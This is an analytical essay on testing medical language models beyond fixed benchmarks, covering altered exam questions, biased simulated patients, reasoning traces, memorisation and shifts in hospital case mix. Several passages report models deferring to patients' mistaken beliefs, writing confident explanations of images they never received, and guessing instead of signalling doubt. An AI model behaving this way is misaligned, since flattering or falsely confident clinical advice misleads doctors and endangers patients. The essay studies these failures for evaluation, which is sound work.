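A tool's usefulness to a doctor depends on how often it is right about her own patients, but most published accuracy figures come from fixed sets of exam questions. An out-of-distribution test checks whether a model stays as accurate on cases that differ in a known way from those it was trained or previously scored on. Researchers can write new cases or alter old ones.

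To alter a case, a researcher first names what will change and decides, before running anything, whether the right answer should change with it. She then runs the model several times on both versions and compares the answers and the traces. Some alterations to the record of the anaemic man would be:

| Alteration | Should the advice change? | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| The blood results appear in a different order | No | The tool drops the referral |
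| He insists that his painkillers are to blame | No | The tool tells him to stop ibuprofen and wait |
| The record mentions that he is moving house | No | The trace blames stress for his tiredness |
| His ferritin is 200 instead of 8 | Yes | The trace still calls him iron deficient |
| He had normal examinations of stomach and bowel last month | Yes | The tool orders both again |

A useful test needs both kinds of alteration, because a tool that recommended endoscopy for every patient would pass the first three rows, and one that answered at random would often change its advice in the last two.

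### Alterations that should not matter

Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question does not change its medical content. Xu and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, on 200 questions from each of three sets. Its accuracy on MedQA fell from 76.5% to 32.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and it fell by 27 and 45 percentage points on the other two. These drops could mean that GPT-4o-mini barely used the content of the options, but an error in matching the shuffled letters to the answer key would also push scores towards 25%. Other studies have found much smaller effects, so somebody should repeat this test before anyone relies on its results.

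Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested newer models on 175 *New England Journal of Medicine* questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the accompanying picture, then shuffled the answer options. With the picture, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 67.4% to 70.3%. Without it, GPT-5's fell from 37.7% to 32.0% and Gemini's from 37.1% to 33.1%. After shuffling, GPT-5 therefore got eight more questions right with the picture and ten fewer without it, which looks more like noise than a strong dependence on order. The answers without the picture were also guesses, which shuffling can easily change.

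Real patients ramble, use lay terms and contradict their own test results. To imitate this, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) applied each of six alterations to 40 cases in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*. The alterations were irrelevant detail, lay wording, emotional language, scrambled chronology, a patient account that contradicts the findings, and changed demographics. The researchers ran seven models on the plain and altered versions in December 2025 and January 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the outputs, and its scores agreed well with two clinicians' scores on a sample.

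Lay wording did little harm to the four largest models. Each had picked out the most urgent problem in 39 of the 40 plain cases, and each lost only two of those 39 when the patient described the same problems in everyday language. Contradictions had more effect, as these figures for the same four models show:

| Model | Right on the plain version, of 40 | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Right on the altered version, of 40 |
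|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33 | 9 | 5 | 29 |
| DeepSeek | 34 | 2 | 6 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39 | 4 | 0 | 35 |
| Qwen3-Max | 40 | 6 | 0 | 34 |

GPT-5 reversed 27.3% of its correct judgements (9 of 33). In one case, blood tests pointed to alcohol-related liver disease, but GPT-5 dropped the diagnosis after the patient firmly denied drinking. Shen and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable makes them defer to patients.

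The 27.3% leaves out the five cases in which GPT-5 went from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as nine to five would occur about 42% of the time, so GPT-5's own results are weak evidence that contradictions harm it. The comparison between models is stronger evidence, because the other three models stayed right on five of the nine cases in which GPT-5 went from right to wrong.

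The altered cases also differ from the plain ones in more than the contradiction. In the example Shen and colleagues print, the patient claims perfect control of diabetes in both versions. The plain version labels the night-time hunger as a suspected response to low blood sugar, and the blurred vision and itching as suspected damage to small blood vessels, but the altered version leaves the model to work this out. The missing labels may therefore explain some of GPT-5's reversals. The paper also dates its version of GPT-5 to January 2025, months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it isn't certain which model the researchers tested.

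Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reversed 27.3% of its correct judgements on the contradiction cases. A copy trained further on medical dialogues and exam questions did worse, reversing 50%.

A patient who has already made up his mind is a harder test than one who contradicts a blood result. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to play the patient in 1,273 MedQA cases. In one condition, the patient gave a full, neutral account. In the other, he believed in a particular wrong answer, stressed whatever supported it and played down the rest, but left nothing out. The model being tested chose an option after three rounds of conversation.

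The last column below shows the results for biased patients when the researchers told the model to work step by step and separate objective facts from the patient's opinions.

| Model | Neutral patient | Biased patient | Fall, in points | Effect of the step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 | −2.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 | +2.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 | −7.0 |
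| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 | +2.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 | −5.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 | −2.5 |

Of GPT-3.5 Turbo's wrong answers, 81% matched the patient's belief, compared with the third expected if the errors had been random. As a result, the model agreed with the patient in about 61% of all consultations.

The step-by-step prompt lowered accuracy in four of the six models. However, the models had to give their final answer as a single letter, so they could write out their reasoning during the conversation but not immediately before answering. By contrast, the reasoning model o1-mini fell only from 87.2% to 85.1%. A prompt that asked for all relevant medical possibilities raised accuracy in every model, by 2.5 to 5.5 points.

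All these models date from 2024, and Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated patient is more stubborn than most real ones. In the hint tests, attributing a wrong answer to the patient changed GPT-5.4's result by only four points. That hint was a single sentence rather than a slanted history, so repeating the simulated consultations with current models would be useful.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added an opening such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to 150 MedQA questions. They varied race and sex in six combinations and tested the same six models as in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*. The answer changed in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons.

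Much of this could be chance, since the models' consistency in the earlier paper implies that two runs of an unaltered question would disagree at least 12% of the time. MedGemma-27B is the exception. Its answers changed in 16.0% of comparisons, and chance would explain at most about 8% if the settings were the same. Even that excess may not be demographic bias, because the details the program inserted could contradict the case. When a question did not open with the patient's age, the program inserted an age of 45, even in a case about a newborn, and the sex it inserted could also be wrong.

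### Alterations that should change the answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was the right choice in 68 of them. Six models, prompted to reason step by step, answered both versions of these 68 questions.

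| Model | Right on the original, of 68 | Right on the altered version, of 68 | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 |

(These figures follow the paper's table. Its text gives the falls as 33.8 points for Claude, 36.8 for Gemini and 26.5 for GPT-4o.)

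Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned would do equally well on both versions, because the clinical reasoning is the same, so the lower scores suggest pattern matching. But the altered question is also harder. A test-taker who recognises the right answer in the original can ignore the other options, whereas in the altered version she has to be confident enough to reject every option. If there are three wrong options and she correctly rejects each one 90% of the time, she will reject all three only 73% of the time (0.9³), assuming her judgements are independent, even though she reasons in the same way as before.

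MedQA questions also tend to ask for the *most* appropriate step, so the second-best option may be reasonable once the best one is removed. This is presumably why the clinician could not confirm about a third of the altered questions.

Bedi and colleagues tested only models. Having doctors answer both versions would show how much of the fall in scores comes from difficulty. Another control would replace a *wrong* option with "None of the other answers". The right answer should then stay the same, but a model that handles the phrase badly might still do worse. Difficulty alone doesn't easily explain why the two reasoning models lost so much less than the other four, since all six started with similar scores.

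The sample is small, and DeepSeek-R1's fall amounts to six questions. The paper's confidence intervals are also slightly wrong. Every limit is a multiple of 1/74, so the researchers seem to have computed the intervals on 74 questions instead of 68.

All six models are now old, but *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to 17 models, including GPT-5.2. The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA (a set based on Indian medical entrance exams) and the clinical challenges in *JAMA* journals, which describe a difficult real case and ask what to do next. The researchers replaced the right answer with "None of the Above" and left three wrong ones. On the *JAMA* cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time and GPT-4o did so 30% of the time, with both models choosing a wrong answer in the remaining cases.

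The weakness therefore persists in models newer than those in Bedi's study, although its size is hard to judge. Guo and colleagues applied the swap by rule to thousands of questions, so some may still have contained an acceptable option. If a third of the altered *JAMA* questions did, as seems to have happened in Bedi's sample, a perfect doctor would choose "None of the Above" only about two-thirds of the time.

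For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues kept the options the same but replaced the image with one that matched a wrong answer, which made that answer correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, while GPT-4o's rose slightly from 36.7% to 41.7%. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. Counting how many of the new errors were the originally correct answer would help test this explanation, since a model that misread a difficult image would spread its errors over several options.

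In the other half of *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha and colleagues had each model make a small, realistic change to a case so that a given wrong option became correct, and then answer the new case. In one successful example, the correct loading dose of heparin for a 50 kg man was 1,500 units. MedGemma changed his weight to 100 kg, which doubled the dose to 3,000 units, the target option. In a failed example, a man's case pointed to Crohn's disease, and GPT-4o-mini had to change it so that a different biopsy finding would be the most specific. The model changed the patient's sex from male to female.

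The models succeeded in 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%). MedGemma succeeded in 63.3% of its attempts, compared with the 87.1% of original questions it answered correctly. Some of the failed attempts may have been impossible, because the target was the first option that differed from the model's answer, and a small change can't always make that option right. Language models also did all the judging. Still, most of the models did badly on a task close to the one a trainee faces when a teacher asks what would have changed his mind.

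### Reasoning about clinical records

Hospital notes are longer and messier than exam questions. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on real clinical text in nine languages. The tasks included assigning a diagnosis, extracting drugs and events, and summarising. Each model did every task twice, once giving only its answer and once writing out its reasoning first.

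Of the 95 models, 82 (86.3%) had lower average scores with written reasoning. The best models lost little. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by 1.6 points, DeepSeek-R1 by 2.1 and GPT-4o by 3.5, all from about 44 out of 100. Weaker models tended to lose more. None of the 13 models that improved gained more than 2.2 points. Wu and colleagues reworded the prompts in four ways for four of the models and got similar results.

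It would be a mistake to conclude that reasoning harms performance on clinical records, because some of the models reason before answering whether or not the prompt asks them to. Qwen3-8B has a reasoning mode that can be on or off, and the paper tested it both ways:

| Qwen3-8B | Prompt asks only for the answer | Prompt also asks for written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mode on | 40.0 | 37.1 |
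| Reasoning mode off | 33.9 | 33.3 |

The reasoning that the model learned in training was associated with a gain of about six points, while the extra steps requested by the prompt were associated with small losses. Wu and colleagues therefore mainly measured the effect of asking a model to write out its reasoning in the reply. Part of the loss may also come from formatting. They limited one analysis to models that gave a valid response more than 90% of the time when writing out their reasoning, which implies that other models often did not.

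To see what distinguished the traces that went with errors, Wu and colleagues sorted four models' traces for each task into ten groups by length. Longer traces went with lower scores, as expected, since harder cases take more words. The gap between the two prompts on the same cases also widened with length, from roughly 5% for GPT-4o's shortest traces to 15% for its longest. They take this as a sign that errors accumulate in long chains, but hard cases could also both lengthen the trace and make written reasoning more likely to go wrong.

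They measured grounding, or how closely a trace keeps to the record, by having software extract the medical concepts from both. If C<sub>x</sub> is the set of concepts in the record and C<sub>r</sub> the set in the trace, then

- Coverage = |C<sub>r</sub> ∩ C<sub>x</sub>| / |C<sub>x</sub>|
- Overlap = |C<sub>r</sub> ∩ C<sub>x</sub>| / |C<sub>r</sub> ∪ C<sub>x</sub>|

If the anaemic man's record contained eight concepts and the trace used five of them plus three others, coverage would be 5/8, or 0.63, and overlap would be 5/11, or 0.45. Higher scores on either measure were associated with better answers and a smaller drop in performance when the model wrote out its reasoning. A hospital could compute these scores automatically, but they would be easy to game, because a trace that only copied the record would score 1 on both.

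OpenAI's o3 checked four models' traces on three difficult tasks for errors. It flagged unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's traces and in 23 to 28% of those from three open models. A clinician who reviewed 200 of o3's judgements agreed with 97% of the flags for unsupported claims, so few of these flags were false alarms, but this figure doesn't measure how many errors o3 missed. The clinician also found traces that presented a past illness as a current one.

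Step-by-step prompts can also make newer models less accurate. In the study by Guo and colleagues, such a prompt lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 10 to 13 points on all three question sets. It helped 12 of the 17 models on MedQA but only 7 on the *JAMA* cases. The benefit seems to shrink as questions become less like a standard exam, although the *JAMA* cases are also harder.

A single pair of prompts can't show which feature of a prompt matters. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), a study of medical language models, varies prompt features separately on MedMCQA. It compares direct and step-by-step answers with and without solved examples, and changes which examples the model sees and in what order. In another experiment, the model gets a full research abstract, a shortened one, only the background or only the conclusions. The study also tests whether asking each question with the options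 in several orders and taking the majority answer reduces sensitivity to option order.

### Whether the trace shows the trouble

A fall in accuracy would be less dangerous if doctors could detect it from the reasoning trace. The trace might contain hedging, contradictions or a request for a missing test result, any of which would alert a doctor to take more care. Doctors have no such warning if the trace reads just as smoothly when the answer is wrong.

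There is very little direct evidence on whether a model's wording becomes less certain when its answer is wrong. Bedi and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning but scored only the chosen option. Zuo and colleagues collected single-letter answers, and Shen and colleagues scored findings and judgements. None of them reported whether the wording changed in this way.

Wu and colleagues came closest, by comparing the words in traces that led to right and wrong answers, after removing any word that also appeared in the record. Numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt" (platelet count) were more common in traces with wrong answers, while names of diseases and treatments were more common in those with right answers. These words indicate the kind of task that goes wrong, such as one that depends on laboratory values, but they don't express doubt, so they would give a reader no obvious reason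 to be suspicious. A reader can also see how long a trace is, but Wu and colleagues compared lengths only between traces from the same model on the same task, and a doctor reading one trace has no others to compare it with.

Gu and colleagues read models' explanations and found several that sounded confident but were wrong. Some described features of an image that the model had never received. In others, the model misread the image early and elaborated on the mistake with each step. The researchers give examples but don't report how often these errors occurred, and they obtained some of the explanations by asking GPT-5 for its reasons after it had answered.

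In one of their tests, the text did reveal the problem. When they removed the picture from questions that needed it, GPT-4o often declined to answer, so it scored only 3.4%. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 guessed, and got about 37% right. The models that guessed look better on a leaderboard, although a doctor would learn more from a refusal.

Guo and colleagues measured something similar by offering the models a way to express doubt. When they added "I don't know" to the wrong options and "None of the Above", GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases. In another version, "I need assistance" was the only alternative to three wrong answers, and GPT-5.2 chose it in about 20% of the *JAMA* cases, less often than a random guesser would. These results are not encouraging, although a model might choose a wrong option and still express doubt in its text. Xu's finding that traces seldom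 reflected a changed clinical detail is not encouraging either.

Many researchers already have the data to measure this. They could take the cases in which an alteration turned a right answer into a wrong one, mix in cases in which the answer stayed right, and have readers who don't know the answers mark every hedge, contradiction and request for information. The comparison with right answers is essential because these signs may be almost as common there. Suppose the tool is wrong 20% of the time, and hedges appear in 30% of traces with wrong answers and 25% of those with right answers. A hedge then raises the chance of an error only from 20% to 23% (0.06 / 0.26), which is too little to act on.

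### Questions the model has already seen

Public test questions, often with their answers, can end up in models' training data. A model trained on a question can give the right answer because it has learned which words follow that question, and then write sensible steps towards it. If the anaemic man's case had appeared in a popular question bank, the tool might recommend endoscopy from memory, and its five steps would look the same.

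Memorising test questions inflates a model's score and can also make the model look fragile when the questions are altered. Suppose a model has memorised 40% of a test and answers 70% of the remaining questions correctly. It will score 82% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7). If an alteration makes memory useless, its score will drop to 70% even though its reasoning is as good as before. A doctor should expect the lower score with new patients of similar difficulty.

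However, a drop alone doesn't prove memorisation. In Bedi's test, a model that remembered the missing answer could easily have worked out that "None of the other answers" was right. Zuo and colleagues warn that some of their models may have seen the MedQA questions, so they present their results as comparisons within each model, not as measures of its true ability.

One of Gu's experiments shows how hard it is to tell whether a model is using the answer options as clues or remembering the question. Without the pictures, GPT-5 got 37.7% of the picture questions right, when guessing would give 20%. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score fell to exactly 20%. GPT-5 might have been using the original options as clues, since a list of similar diseases narrows down what the picture probably showed. But it might also have recognised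 questions it had seen before. The question was often just "What is the diagnosis?", so GPT-5 could only have recognised it by its options. Replacing the options would prevent both.

Fresh questions can separate memorisation from fragility. Researchers would write new questions as hard as the old ones, alter both sets in the same way, and compare four scores. With the figures above, the results might be:

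| | Old questions | Old, altered | New questions | New, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that memorised 40% of the old set | 82% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Model that the alteration confuses | 82% | 70% | 82% | 70% |

Testing only the old questions would show the same 12-point fall in both models. Shen and colleagues had clinicians write all their cases from scratch to avoid this problem. A new set stops being new once its questions spread online, so Prem, Kuppa and colleagues built MedEvalArena, a benchmark whose questions can be regenerated (*Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2026). Each new batch must be as hard as the last, or a change in score could reflect the questions rather than the model.

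## Why patients in a clinic differ from a test set: case mix and data shift

In benchmark shift, researchers alter the test questions deliberately, for example by shuffling answer options or slanting a patient's story. They know what they changed, and every model gets the same altered questions. A hospital that installs the anaemia tool faces data shift, in which the patients, the records or the medicine itself differ from those in the test. Nobody chooses or labels these differences, and they keep changing after the hospital measures them. A tool could therefore pass every test in the previous section and still do badly in a clinic.

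### Four kinds of shift

Let X be what the tool receives, which here is the text of the record, and let Y be what it has to get right, such as the diagnosis. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each combination of record and diagnosis. There are two ways to break it down:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(Y) × P(X given Y)

P(X) is how often each kind of record appears, and P(Y given X) is how likely each diagnosis is for a given record. P(Y) is the prevalence of each diagnosis, and P(X given Y) is how often each kind of record appears among patients with a given diagnosis.

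| Shift | What changes | Example for the anaemia tool |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix | P(X) | Most of the anaemic patients are women in their twenties |
| Prevalence | P(Y) | A screening programme makes bowel cancer rarer |
| Relation between record and outcome | P(Y given X) | A new guideline asks for a stool test before any bowel examination |
| Recording | How the patient's condition becomes X | A new template enters "no weight loss" unless someone deletes it |

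Statisticians call the first three covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept shift. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* uses these names and adds differences in measurement and missing data. It also conjectures that the shifts occur together more often than not, which seems right. If the anaemia clinic starts to accept self-referred patients, its patients will probably be younger and fewer will have cancer. The words "query bowel cancer" may now come from a worried patient's form instead of a nurse, which would make them less informative about the diagnosis.

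### A case mix that hides failures

Suppose the tool is right in 95% of cases involving common conditions and 60% of cases involving rare ones. Test writers favor rare conditions, so common ones make up only 30% of the test cases, compared with 95% of cases in the clinic. The tool's overall accuracy would then be 70.5% on the test and about 93% in the clinic.

| Setting | Share of common cases | Accuracy on common cases | Accuracy on rare cases | Overall accuracy |
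|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 30% | 95% | 60% | 70.5% |
| Clinic, with notes as clear as the test cases | 95% | 95% | 60% | 93.3% |
| Clinic, with messy notes | 95% | 85% | 60% | 83.8% |

The test score is 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 70.5%. Weighting the same two accuracies by the clinic's case mix gives 93.3%, so the test score underestimates how often the tool will be right in ordinary practice.

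The higher average also hides failures on rare conditions. Among 1,000 clinic patients, the tool gets about 48 of the 950 common cases wrong and 20 of the 50 rare ones. The 5% of patients with rare conditions account for about 30% of the errors. If accuracy on rare conditions halved to 30%, the clinic's average would fall by only 1.5 points. The hospital has to score rare cases separately to notice such a drop. Estimating an accuracy of 60% to within ten points either way requires about 92 rare cases, or roughly 1,840 consecutive patients.

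In the last row, abbreviations, copied paragraphs and missing results have cut accuracy on common conditions to 85%. Reweighting the test set can't predict this drop, because it only changes how much each accuracy counts, and the researchers measured both accuracies on clearly written cases. The hospital could easily miss the problem if it compared only the two overall scores. It would see 83.8% against 70.5% and conclude that the tool was doing better than expected, even though the tool was getting common cases wrong three times as often as it did on the test set. A doctor who went on relying on the tool as before would also become less accurate.

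### The same finding at a different prevalence

Suppose the anaemia tool reads the result of a blood test for coeliac disease. In this illustration, the test is positive in 90% of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and negative in 90% of people without it (its specificity).

| Among 1,000 patients | Half have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Have it and test positive | 450 | 18 |
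| Do not have it and test positive | 50 | 98 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 90% | 15.5% |

A trace might include the step "The positive antibody test points to coeliac disease, which explains his iron deficiency." In an exam vignette this is usually good reasoning, because the case's author probably included the abnormal result for a reason. In a clinic where 2% of the patients tested have the disease, more than five in six positive results are false.

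A grader could easily pass the step, because a positive test does make coeliac disease more likely in both settings. The mistake is in how strongly the trace states the conclusion. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 0.9/0.1 = 9, which takes even odds to 9 to 1 but odds of 1 to 49 only to 9 to 49. A trace that never gives the starting odds reads the same in both clinics. Such a trace could also be entirely faithful, if the model did treat the result as near proof.

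A language model may be especially prone to this error because it has learned from textbooks, case reports and exam questions, in which abnormal findings tend to lead to a diagnosis. A hospital could have the tool report how common each suspected condition is among the hospital's patients, and the doctor could check that number. Testing whether the number affects the tool's answer would require an ablation.

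Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, draw a more sweeping conclusion from similar figures. They imagine a program that detects pneumonia with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and point out that a doctor can't determine from these figures whether a particular positive result is correct. That is true, but combined with the prevalence, the figures give the probability that it is correct, which is about 90% when half the patients have pneumonia and 16% when 2% do. Toma and Yusupov accept that programs can produce such probabilities, but object that a diagnosis often requires certainty. Doctors often act without it, though. For example, the anaemic man should have his endoscopy even if the chance of cancer is well below half.

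The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from place to place, but they may not. Patients at a specialist centre often have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect, so a test that catches 90% of cases there may catch a smaller share in general practice.

### Records that contain the doctor's opinion

A clinical record partly reflects what doctors already suspected. A doctor who orders a ferritin test suspects iron deficiency, and one who orders an urgent scan suspects something more serious. A model can learn to detect these suspicions instead of the disease.

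*Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* estimates how much this can inflate test scores. The researchers collected data on 207,487 patients from 13 datasets of X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings, discharge summaries and recorded body sounds. Tests on outside data showed that the usual methods of training and testing had overestimated accuracy by 20% on average. The researchers attribute this to shortcuts hidden in how hospitals acquire data. For example, patients with suspected scarring of the lungs may get a scan set up to confirm it, while other patients get a generic one. Most of this evidence concerns images and signals, but a language model reading a record has even more shortcuts available, because doctors also write down their suspicions.

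This also makes it hard to use old records to evaluate how well a tool chooses investigations. *Safe to Stop?* (2026) builds such an evaluation from the records of 1,834 emergency patients with abdominal pain. The program starts with the history and first measurements, then requests one of 12 groups of tests at a time and receives the recorded result. If the original doctors never ordered the test, the program is told only that no result exists, and the request still counts against it. The paper states that this setup does not simulate what would have happened under different testing decisions. A program that requests a useful test the doctors overlooked will therefore look wasteful, and the missing result is also a clue that the doctors saw no need for the test.

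The person who writes the note is often the person the tool advises. If the family doctor already believes that ibuprofen caused the bleeding, her note will probably focus on the ibuprofen and may leave out the weight loss she didn't ask about. The tool may then agree with her and give reasons, and she may take this as a second opinion even though it partly repeats her own. In the hint tests, GPT-5.4 was far more likely to adopt a wrong answer when the hint came from an authority, as a doctor's note does. Doctors also copy old notes forward, so the tool may rely on a result that is months old. The doctor can spot this if the trace cites the result with its date.

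Outcomes arrive late, or only for some patients. Suppose the tool refers 200 of 1,000 anaemic patients for endoscopy, and the examinations find 20 cancers. Another five of the 800 patients it did not refer also have cancer. At the end of the month, the hospital knows only of the first 20 cancers, so the tool appears to have caught 100%. Its true sensitivity is 80%, but the hospital will learn this only when the other five patients seek care for symptoms, perhaps at a different hospital.

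Using the tool can also change the data. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* points out that a new algorithm may alter practice and so produce data unlike its training data. If the anaemia tool keeps prompting doctors for a ferritin result, they may start to order one for every tired patient. A ferritin result in the record then no longer shows that a doctor suspected a problem, and the tool is used on many more patients with nothing seriously wrong.

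### Separating the patients from the tool

When a tool scores differently in a new hospital, either the patients differ or the tool performs worse on the same kind of patient. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to separate these explanations in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies of clinical prediction models*. The researcher first measures how similar the two groups of patients are, then measures the model's performance in the new group, and finally interprets that performance in light of the similarity.

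For the first step, the researcher can fit a "membership model", which predicts from a patient's characteristics whether the patient came from the original group or the new one. The c-statistic measures the model's performance as the probability that it gives a higher score to a random patient from the original group than to a random patient from the new one. A value near 0.5 means that the model distinguishes the groups no better than chance. *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders* applies this method to forecasts of who will stay off work, with a membership model that includes the outcomes, gender and every predictor.

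The meaning of a good validation score depends on how much the new patients differ from those used to develop the model. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* distinguishes reproducibility, or valid predictions for very similar patients, from transportability, or valid predictions for related but different patients. *Transdiagnostic Risk Calculator for the Automatic Detection of Individuals at Risk*, a study of a tool that predicts psychosis, notes that external validation tests transportability only if the case mix differs. If an anaemia tool keeps its accuracy in a neighbouring practice with nearly identical patients, it has shown reproducibility. A clinic with a different case mix, such as one full of women in their twenties, would be a harder test.

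Researchers developed these methods for models that calculate a risk from a few fixed variables. A hospital can apply the same idea to a language model by giving the test results the clinic's case mix and comparing three numbers. In the worked example,

- Difference due to case mix = 93.25 − 70.5 = +22.75 points
- Difference that remains = 83.75 − 93.25 = −9.5 points

The two add up to the 13.25 points by which the clinic's score exceeds the test score, and the second is more concerning.

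The 9.5-point drop is a fair measure of lost performance only if the case categories are narrow enough. If the clinic's common cases are harder than the test's common cases, some of the drop reflects differences in the patients. The hospital could check by having clinicians rewrite a sample of its notes as clear vignettes, without adding or removing any facts, and running the tool on both versions. If accuracy on common cases returned to 95% with the vignettes, the way the notes are written would explain the drop on those cases.

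A membership model fitted to raw text would be of little use here because it could probably separate exam vignettes from hospital notes on style alone. Its c-statistic would then be close to 1 even if the patients were identical. Age, sex, condition, severity and setting are better inputs. Even with these, as *A Unified Framework* notes, finding no difference in the data does not prove there is no shift, since two groups can match on everything recorded and still differ in something unrecorded.

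Membership scores can also serve as weights when building a model, as they do in Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues' *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* (2025). Toma and Yusupov propose a second program that warns the doctor when a patient is unlike those in the training data, in effect a membership check on one person. Outsiders seldom know what a commercial language model's training data contained, so a hospital would have to compare the patient with its own validation cases instead.

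Reweighting can make a few rare cases count for more, but it doesn't help with a kind of patient who is missing from the test set. If the test set included no healthy people, for example, there is no accuracy figure for that group, and so nothing to reweight.

### The sepsis alert at Michigan

The best-known external validation of a clinical prediction tool predates hospitals' use of language models. Epic, whose record software many US hospitals use, sold a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays (7%). At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of these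 (67%). It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, only 12% of which involved sepsis. Its area under the curve (c-statistic), which measures how well it distinguished patients with sepsis from the rest, was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Only 12% of alerts were correct, in large part because few of the patients had sepsis. The counts imply a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, and at those rates about 66% of alerts would be correct if half the patients had sepsis. Low prevalence can't explain the missed cases. The fall in the area under the curve could have more than one cause. Similar patients are harder to rank by risk, so the area can be smaller in a more uniform group even if every individual risk estimate is right.

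The same hospital switched the alert off in April 2020. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe the episode in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. The pandemic had changed who was in the hospital and what a fever indicated, since a feverish patient was now much more likely to have COVID-19 than bacterial sepsis. So the case mix and the relation between X and Y shifted together. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a review, also describes the shutdown but mentions only the change in patient demographics.

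Finlayson and colleagues sort the causes of shift into changes in technology, population and setting, and behaviour, and they want clinicians to learn to recognise them. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* compares shift to a new situation that doesn't fit a clinician's past experience. The clinician sees the mismatch and proceeds with caution, but a program may not detect it and may go on making confident predictions.

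Epic's model produced only a score, and a doctor who saw too many false alarms could learn to ignore it. A language model would also have written reasons, such as "Fever, a fast heart rate and low oxygen suggest sepsis, so start antibiotics." That step would have been acceptable in 2019. In April 2020 the same symptoms would have fit many patients with COVID-19, and nothing in the wording would have shown that the reasoning was out of date.

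Slower changes matter too. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tests a different sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010, on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 admissions, 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than in the earlier period. Differences between hospitals can be just as large. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 deep-learning programs for radiology, of which 81% were less accurate on outside data. For nearly a quarter, the area under the curve fell by at least 0.1.

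### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has achieved impressive results on an unusual case mix. It uses a language model to simulate a panel of doctors discussing a case. The panel starts with a short description, then asks questions, orders tests and revises its list of diagnoses until it settles on one. A second model supplies the answers from the case file. Microsoft first reported results in 2025, using OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI has since replaced. *Science* published the peer-reviewed study on 22 October 2026, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*.

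IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) gives the accuracy on two sets of cases:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 published *New England Journal of Medicine* cases | 83.2% | 36.1% | 47.1 |
| 325 emergency patients whom the hospital admitted | 80.3% | 46.8% | 33.5 |

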